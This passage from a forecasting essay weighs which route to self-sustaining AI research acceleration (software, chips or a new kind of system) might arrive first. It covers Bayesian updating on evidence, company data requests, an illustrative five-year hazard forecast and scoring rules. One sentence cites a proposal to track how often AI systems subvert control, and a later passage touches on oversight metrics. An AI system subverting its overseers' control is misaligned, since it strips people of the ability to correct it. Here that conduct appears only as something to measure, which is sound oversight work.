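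A route can even lose its backers before any route has arrived. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, point out that nobody can pull ahead in models like Loury's, because past research doesn't affect a firm's present chances. In their own model, experience raises a firm's hazard, and two firms would both lose money if neither dropped out. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where it is worth staying whatever its rival does. The rival foresees this and drops out immediately, even if it is only slightly behind and would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

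This result holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If research has stages, a follower can reach the second stage first by luck, which gives it a reason to stay in the race. This may help route C, where a single discovery about how to learn could put a small group ahead. The threat to chips is also weaker, because the companies that lead in software need more computing power themselves and so keep paying for better chips even when they expect the software route to arrive first.

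More money for the whole field may raise some hazards more than others, although the earlier example of an investment surge assumed it would raise them all equally. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that higher rewards attract more firms, and that each firm then cares more about being first and turns to projects it can finish quickly. They studied drug companies in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. By their estimate, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if someone had allocated research for the greatest benefit to society. Instead, too many firms worked on treatments, which were less valuable but quicker to develop.

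By analogy, a surge of investment in AI would favour software, which has three-month rounds, over chips, which take years. The analogy is imperfect because the model of Bryan and colleagues relies on an effective treatment making a vaccine less valuable, whereas better software can make chips more valuable by getting more useful work out of each one. Companies therefore have less reason to neglect chips.

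Investors can also move money from one route to another. Suppose software gets 80% of the money for five years, conditions are good or bad as in the shared-driver example, and no route arrives. The expected hazard for chips falls from 0.019 to 0.011, because bad conditions now look more likely. If investors then lose patience with software and give chips the 80% instead, the hazard for chips doubles to 0.022, slightly above its starting value. A forecaster who tracked only the general mood about AI would have lowered the estimate for chips when funding for chips was rising.

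## What evidence would separate the routes

Many developments in AI raise every route's hazard at once. A model with better benchmark scores can probably do more software research, help more with chip design and try more unusual methods, and new investment pays for all three. Such developments are a reason to expect self-improving AI sooner, but they are weak evidence about which route will arrive first.

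Evidence supports a route only if it is more likely when that route is strong than when it is weak. A speed-up at a leading AI company often fails this test. Research gets faster when AI first takes over work from people, whether or not the software loop can sustain itself, and also when the company adds chips and staff. Outsiders may not see the speed-up at all. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace. Adding the newer internal models rules this out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

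### How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule turns this test into arithmetic. For a strong or weak software loop, it is

odds after = odds before × P(observation | strong) / P(observation | weak)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a forecaster starts with even odds that the loop is strong, an observation six times as likely under a strong loop as under a weak one raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. An observation only 1.2 times as likely raises them to 1.2 to 1, or 55%. If route A has a hazard of 0.20 a year when the loop is strong and none when it is weak, its expected hazard rises from 0.10 to 0.17 in the first case and to 0.11 in the second.

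A record score on a coding benchmark is weak evidence about the loop, because models have kept improving either way. A forecaster might put the probability of a record within a year at 90% if the loop is strong and 75% if it is weak, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

A ratio of six requires something closer to a direct test. Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose chips and staff stay fixed. If the returns to research are 1.2, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 0.79 times as long as the first. If they are 0.8, it takes 1.41 times as long. When the first doubling takes three months, the third should therefore take about 2.4 months or 4.2 months. Now suppose the company measures a ratio of 0.8, with a typical error of about 30% (a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm). The likelihood ratio is

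exp(−(ln 0.8 − ln 0.79)² / (2 × 0.3²)) / exp(−(ln 0.8 − ln 1.41)² / (2 × 0.3²)) ≈ 6

With errors half as large, the same measurement would be more than a thousand times as likely under the strong loop as under the alternative. Better measurement can therefore be more useful than further examples of impressive work. However, the calculation understates the difficulty of forecasting because it considers only two values of r, and this method could not distinguish values as close as 1.02 and 0.98.

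The doubling of Anthropic's pace should have a likelihood ratio much smaller than six. A weak loop would also produce a jump like this, but the lack of obvious bottlenecks fits a strong loop somewhat better. A ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems reasonable, which would raise a 50% probability of a strong loop to between 55% and 67%. Publishing more of the evidence might not settle the question, since METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

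Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. AP (2026) and Bot Mutiny both reported the doubling of Anthropic's pace, but both took it from METR. If two independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 3, the first moves even odds to 75% and the second moves them to 90%. If the second only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

### Eight observations

The table shows how eight observations would change each route's chance of coming first. "Little change" means any effect is indirect or much smaller than the others in the row.

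| Observation | Route A (software) | Route B (chips) | Route C (a different kind of system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores or investment rise faster than expected | More likely: better models do more research | Slightly more likely: chip research also gains, but software may get there first | Slightly more likely: unusual methods also get more money and help |
| Software doublings get shorter while computing power and staff stay flat | Much more likely: a strong software loop should do this | Less likely: software may accelerate before new chips arrive | Less likely: existing methods are working |
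| Progress stalls when computing power is short, despite plentiful AI researchers | Less likely: experiments limit the loop | More likely: better or cheaper chips would relieve the shortage | Slightly more likely: companies look for methods that need fewer chips |
| AI shortens the whole cycle from chip design to installation | Little change: the new chips help only later | More likely: each round of the chip loop takes less time | Little change |
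| Robots build and maintain chip factory equipment | Little change | Much more likely: AI can expand production without more workers | Little change |
| Improved agents prove to be better improvers, with the same model and budget | Slightly more likely: companies can use the agents with their next models | Little change | Much more likely: the system can improve without a successor model |
| AI does all the software research, but doublings get longer | Much less likely: automation has happened and the loop is weak | More likely: companies move money and AI researchers to chips | More likely: companies have more reason to try new methods |
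| A new learning method matches leading models with far less computing power | Less likely: it may replace current methods before they accelerate | Less likely: the shortage of chips matters less | Much more likely: a different kind of system is now competitive |

A test with flat computing power is hard to arrange because no leading company wants to stop buying chips, but an accident may provide one. If a fire delays a company's new data centre by a year, the delay is unrelated to the quality of its research, so its progress during that year is informative. A company that is short of chips because investors have lost faith in it is a worse test, since it may also be losing researchers.

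A shortage of computing power becomes a good test of how easily researchers can replace experiments only after automated researchers are plentiful. In Tadepalli's model of research, halving the computing power for experiments slows progress by 27%. If researchers and experiments replace each other as poorly as labour and capital do in American manufacturing (an elasticity of 0.7, with equal starting weights), the same cut slows progress by 31%. These figures are too close for us to learn much from a shortage today. With a hundred times as much research labour, the slowdown is still 27% in Tadepalli's model but 46% in the other.

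For chips, a forecaster should measure the whole cycle, from design to installation. Suppose design takes 18 months, and manufacture and installation take another 12. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls from 30 months to 21, a 30% reduction. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the cycle would still take a year. A report that AI has designed a chip in weeks is therefore weaker evidence for route B than it sounds, unless the factories are getting faster too.

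Work on factory equipment is more specific to route B. Robots in warehouses or car plants would show general progress in robotics, but chip factories rely on machines that few companies can build. A robot that installed and aligned the parts of such a machine without a technician would remove a human step from the loop. The evidence would be even stronger if the factory using that machine opened earlier than its competitors.

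Tests of self-improving agents need to run for several generations, but the inconclusive AIDE² ignition test covered only one. A stronger experiment would let each generation produce the next, keep the model and budget fixed, and measure whether later generations find gains faster than earlier ones. If the gains disappeared on new tasks, the agents would only have become better at the original tasks.

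Forecasters should apply the same calculation to disappointing results as to encouraging ones. If the company in the earlier example found that the third doubling took 1.4 times as long as the first, the probability of the strong loop would fall from 50% to about 14%. A forecaster who raises route A's hazard after every impressive demonstration but never lowers it after a disappointing measurement will end up too confident.

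### The measurements that governments and companies propose

On 29 November 2026, the British government published a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems. The German account in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) gives the letter's main indicators:

- OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.
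- Agents complete almost half of these research tasks, which take several hours each, without human help.
- Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising. In February, the figure was below 1%.
- METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

The figures for agent work and AI leadership measure automation. They help a forecaster estimate when route A's period of high hazard will begin, but they could reach their maximum even if the loop were weak. METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns the pace of progress, although a single doubling of that pace is consistent with either a weak or a strong loop. None of these indicators covers chip design or chip factories.

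AISI's *Technical primer* notes that people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation of AI development. It also says that progress could either slow down or speed up, so a government that wants warning of an acceleration needs to track both the amount of automation and the pace of progress after automation.

Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The allocation figures are the most useful for telling routes apart, because they could show whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck. The oversight figures bear more on the hazard of a deliberate halt, since governments would have more reason to stop work that nobody could supervise.

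Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks alone may miss what happens inside companies. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert control, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A rising capital share is ambiguous, because capital includes both the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. Companies would need to report the two separately.

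*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for a dashboard that combines AI's share of code changes and completed experiments with effective compute and compute multipliers, which measure how much more a given amount of hardware can do with better algorithms. Using both kinds of figures is better than using either alone. If AI's share of the work rises from 30% to 90% but the multiplier keeps growing at its old rate, the extra automation is probably contributing less to progress than it seems.

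Most such measures still describe only parts of the self-improvement loop. Burtsev objects that current evaluations don't identify how a gain in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. That effect distinguishes a loop that strengthens itself from an assistant that is only useful.

### The data that would test the loop

Cunningham and colleagues make the most detailed requests, asking companies to publish data that would help estimate each link in the software loop. The largest gaps are in data on how fast software efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided, and how much AI directly contributes to technical advances. The table lists the requests that matter most for distinguishing the routes.

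| Data requested from companies | What it would help to establish | What it could separate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024 | How fast software efficiency is growing | A strong software loop from a weak one, once research effort is known |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI inference over time | How fast research effort is growing and which input is scarce | Route A from route B |
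| Progress by teams with random amounts of labour and computing power | Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments | Route A from route B |
| A randomised trial of research productivity with more capable models | How much each gain in capability speeds up research | A strong software loop from a weak one |
| Software efficiency at several scales of training | Whether progress depends on larger training runs | Route A from route B |
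| Revenue and the cost of raising money | How quickly better AI pays for more inputs | Mostly early arrivals from late ones |

Inference here means running a finished model, for example as an automated researcher. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on it for research, and the gap has a large effect on estimates of r. Growth in total research effort is a weighted average:

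g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

For labour (L), experiments (E) and inference (K), g is the logarithmic growth rate and S is the share of spending. Suppose that staff and experiments triple in a year, inference grows a hundredfold, and software efficiency triples. Leaving inference out of the calculation gives an r of 1. If inference receives 1% of spending, research effort grows 3.1-fold and r is 0.97. If it receives 10%, effort grows 4.3-fold and r is 0.76.

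This method divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, so it works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. It is least reliable when effort suddenly grows faster, which is the change forecasters most want to detect. Efficiency takes time to respond to the extra effort, so the ratio understates the strength of the loop.

Spending shares can also show whether a shortage of experiments is developing. If companies minimise their costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research output with respect to that input. If researchers and experiments each start with half the money, and automation then makes research labour ten times as plentiful relative to experiments, the effect on shares depends on how easily one can replace the other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the share going to experiments rises to 73%. With an elasticity of 1.5,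 which means easier substitution, it falls to 32%. A rising share would favour route B, and a falling share would favour route A. But companies sign chip contracts years ahead, so the shares may take a while to reflect a shortage.

The cheapest evidence to request is a survey in which managers estimate how many times as much progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. Answers of 1.1, 1.7 and 2 would indicate that computing power was the main constraint. Under Tadepalli's model, the answers would be about 1.5, 1.4 and 2. Managers may be as unreliable as other staff at estimating productivity, but their answers would cost almost nothing to collect and could show where a randomised experiment was worth the expense.

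Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones because software results are easy to check. This would favour route A without providing the revenue or practical skills that route B needs. Data on which kinds of algorithm AI improves would help identify such an acceleration, and would also show whether progress came from a process close to its ceiling.

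The requests would leave route B poorly measured because they cover the computing power that companies use but not AI's part in designing or making the chips. Cunningham and colleagues name hardware as a subject for later work. To forecast route B, forecasters would need chip companies to report how long each stage of a new chip takes, how much design work AI does, and how many factory jobs still need people. Without those figures, a forecaster who follows software closely might still miss the first signs that chip development is speeding up.

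### A five-year forecast

This forecast for 2027 to 2031 is purely illustrative. Each cell gives the yearly hazard, then the probability that the outcome happens in that year and before any other outcome.

| Year | Nothing has happened before this year | Route A | Route B | Route C | Lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.08 → 8.0% | 0 → 0% | 0.01 → 1.0% | 0.02 → 2.0% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 0.12 → 10.7% | 0.01 → 0.9% | 0.01 → 0.9% | 0.02 → 1.8% |
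| 3 | 74.8% | 0.15 → 11.2% | 0.02 → 1.5% | 0.01 → 0.7% | 0.02 → 1.5% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 0.15 → 9.0% | 0.04 → 2.4% | 0.02 → 1.2% | 0.02 → 1.2% |
| 5 | 46.1% | 0.15 → 6.9% | 0.05 → 2.3% | 0.02 → 0.9% | 0.02 → 0.9% |
| Total | | 46% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The remaining 35% is the probability of no arrival and no lasting halt by the end of 2031.

Route A's hazard rises for the first three years as AI takes over more research. It then levels off because it is increasingly likely that companies have already automated their research and found the loop to be weak. Route B's hazard starts at zero because turning an AI-assisted design into a useful stock of chips takes time. Route C's hazard doubles in year 4, when companies may have many automated researchers and more reason to look for new methods.

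In year 1, the hazards are 0.08 for A, 0 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.02 for a halt. They add up to 0.11, so the probability that nothing happens that year is 89%. Since nothing could have happened before year 1, each hazard is also the probability of its outcome in year 1.

In year 2, the hazards apply only to that 89%. The probability is 0.12 × 0.89, or 10.7%, for route A; 0.01 × 0.89, or 0.9%, for each of routes B and C; and 0.02 × 0.89, or 1.8%, for a halt. The year's hazards add up to 0.16, so the probability of reaching year 3 with no arrival or halt is 0.89 × 0.84, or 74.8%. Route A's cumulative incidence after two years is 8.0% + 10.7%, or 18.7%.

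Route A's hazards suit someone who takes the faster extrapolations of automated research seriously. They are roughly double those in the earlier example based on the AI Futures forecasts, which averaged about 0.07 a year over the same period. The next table shows the effect of halving A's hazards alone, along with the effects of two other changes.

| Five-year probability | Original forecast | Route A's hazards halved | Route B's hazards doubled | All three routes' hazards raised by 30% |
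|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A first | 46% | 26% | 45% | 54% |
| Route B first | 7% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Route C first | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Lasting halt first | 7% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| None of these | 35% | 52% | 30% | 25% |

(One column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Halving route A's hazards lowers its probability by 20 percentage points, and 17 of those points go to "none of these". Route B gains less than two points, because five years is little time for it to arrive. A forecaster who loses confidence in the software route should therefore mostly expect a later arrival, at least over this horizon.

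Doubling route B's hazards nearly doubles its probability but lowers A's by only one percentage point, since most of B's hazard comes late. Raising all three routes' hazards increases the chance of an arrival from 58% to 68% but barely changes route A's share of those arrivals, which goes from 79% to 80%. Good news about AI in general should produce this second pattern.

### Scoring the date and the route together

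The forecast has 21 possible results: four outcomes in each of five years, plus none of them. To score it, one looks up the probability p that it gave to the result that happened, and calculates

score = −ln p

This is the logarithmic score, and a lower score is better. The forecast put 11% on the cell for route A arriving in year 3, so it would score 2.19 if that happened. A forecast with equal weight on all 21 cells would score −ln(1/21), or 3.04.

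Forecasters get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks one outcome is 70% likely and its only alternative 30%. Reporting those figures gives an expected score of 0.61, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90% and 10% raises it to 0.76, because the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the reward for being right. If the score were simply the probability given to the correct outcome, with higher scores better, the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

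Splitting the score into date and route shows where a forecast succeeded. The original forecast gave a 15.0% probability to some arrival or halt in year 3, with three-quarters of that on route A. Its score of 2.19 is therefore 1.90 for the date plus 0.29 for the route. The equal-weight forecast scores 1.66 for the date and 1.39 for the route. The equal-weight forecast did slightly better on the date, so the original forecast's advantage comes entirely from the route. A forecast of the arrival date alone would not have shown this.

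The score is also a sum of yearly scores. The probability of 11.2% is the product of the probabilities of no arrival in year 1 (0.89), no arrival in year 2 (0.84) and an arrival by A in year 3 (0.15), so the three yearly scores are 0.12, 0.17 and 1.90. Forecasters can compare their hazards after each year instead of waiting until 2031.

Giving route B a probability of zero in year 1 is dangerous because if B did arrive that year, the score would be infinite, and no later success could make up for it. A forecaster who considers the event very unlikely but not impossible should give it a small probability. At 0.1%, the penalty would be 6.9, which is severe but finite.

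One result can't settle which forecaster has better judgement. If A arrives in year 3, the version with A's hazards halved scores 2.77, which is 0.58 worse than the original forecast. A difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and here the ratio is 1.8. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts even odds should then give the original 64%. If no route arrives by the end of 2031, the halved version does better, scoring 0.66 against the original's 1.05.

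Forecasts of the observations in the evidence table would provide more data on forecasters' accuracy. Forecasters could predict whether a company's next doubling of efficiency will take less time than the last, or when a chip with a mostly AI-designed processor core will reach data centres. These questions resolve sooner and more often than questions about when self-improving AI will arrive. A good record on them would be a reason to trust a forecaster's hazard estimates, though predicting the next chip is easier than predicting what happens once AI designs all chips.

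### When people disagree about the route

Attribution can be hard even with an agreed threshold. For example, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra concluded days later that the company had already crossed it.

The threshold's wording is compatible with both positions. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubled pace, and it could expect that pace months before it happens. People can also disagree about which earlier rate was sustained and is therefore the baseline. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and Tadepalli less than half, but both might call AI a plausible cause, which is all the threshold requires. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

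A forecasting question needs stricter wording. One could ask, "Will self-sustaining acceleration begin at any AI company between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, and if so, by which route?" The rules would use the earlier test of three successively shorter doublings and count the first day of the first doubling as the arrival date. If that doubling took eight months, all three might take almost two years, so the question should stay open until the end of 2033.

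The rules also have to remove the effect of outside inputs, because no company will hold them fixed. The question could specify a formula for this in advance. Suppose a company's software progress becomes twice as fast while it buys twice as much computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, the extra computing power alone would raise the pace by 37%, so the adjusted pace is 2/1.37, or 1.46 times the old one. The formula may be wrong, but it would ensure that everyone forecasts the same event. Computing power from AI-designed or AI-built chips would need separate treatment, because in route B it is part of the self-improvement loop.

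To decide the route, a panel would then have to judge what would have happened without AI-improved chips or without a new kind of system. It could use the two questions in the attribution rule and save time by starting with a presumption. For instance, if chips that depended on AI for their design supplied less than a tenth of the company's computing power when the acceleration began, the panel would rule out route B unless someone showed that those chips were essential. The panel should publish its reasons, because a few unusual chips might matter more than their share of computing power suggests.

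The judges need access to private data. METR's assessment is a useful precedent, because METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. A question could resolve on a published verdict from a named evaluator while the data stayed confidential. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The organisers should also name a substitute in case the first evaluator loses access. They should state when they will cancel the question for lack of evidence, because treating missing evidence as "no arrival" would reward forecasters for expecting secrecy.

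Some arrivals will be mixed. If the panel decides that one in year 3 was 70% route A and 30% route B, the score can use the same weights. The original forecast gave those cells 11.2% and 1.5%, so its score is

−0.7 × ln 0.112 − 0.3 × ln 0.015 = 2.79

When the panel knows that the arrival was either A or B but lacks the evidence to tell which, it can merge the two cells. Their combined probability is 12.7%, which gives a score of 2.06. The organisers have to choose the method for each case before forecasting begins, because the merged score is more lenient and forecasters would otherwise argue for it afterwards.

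The forecasting question also needs a rule for what counts as a lasting halt, since nobody can verify that a halt will last forever. It could count a halt that began by the end of 2031, covered every leading developer and was still in force when the question closed at the end of 2033. If companies resumed work in 2034, the result would not change.
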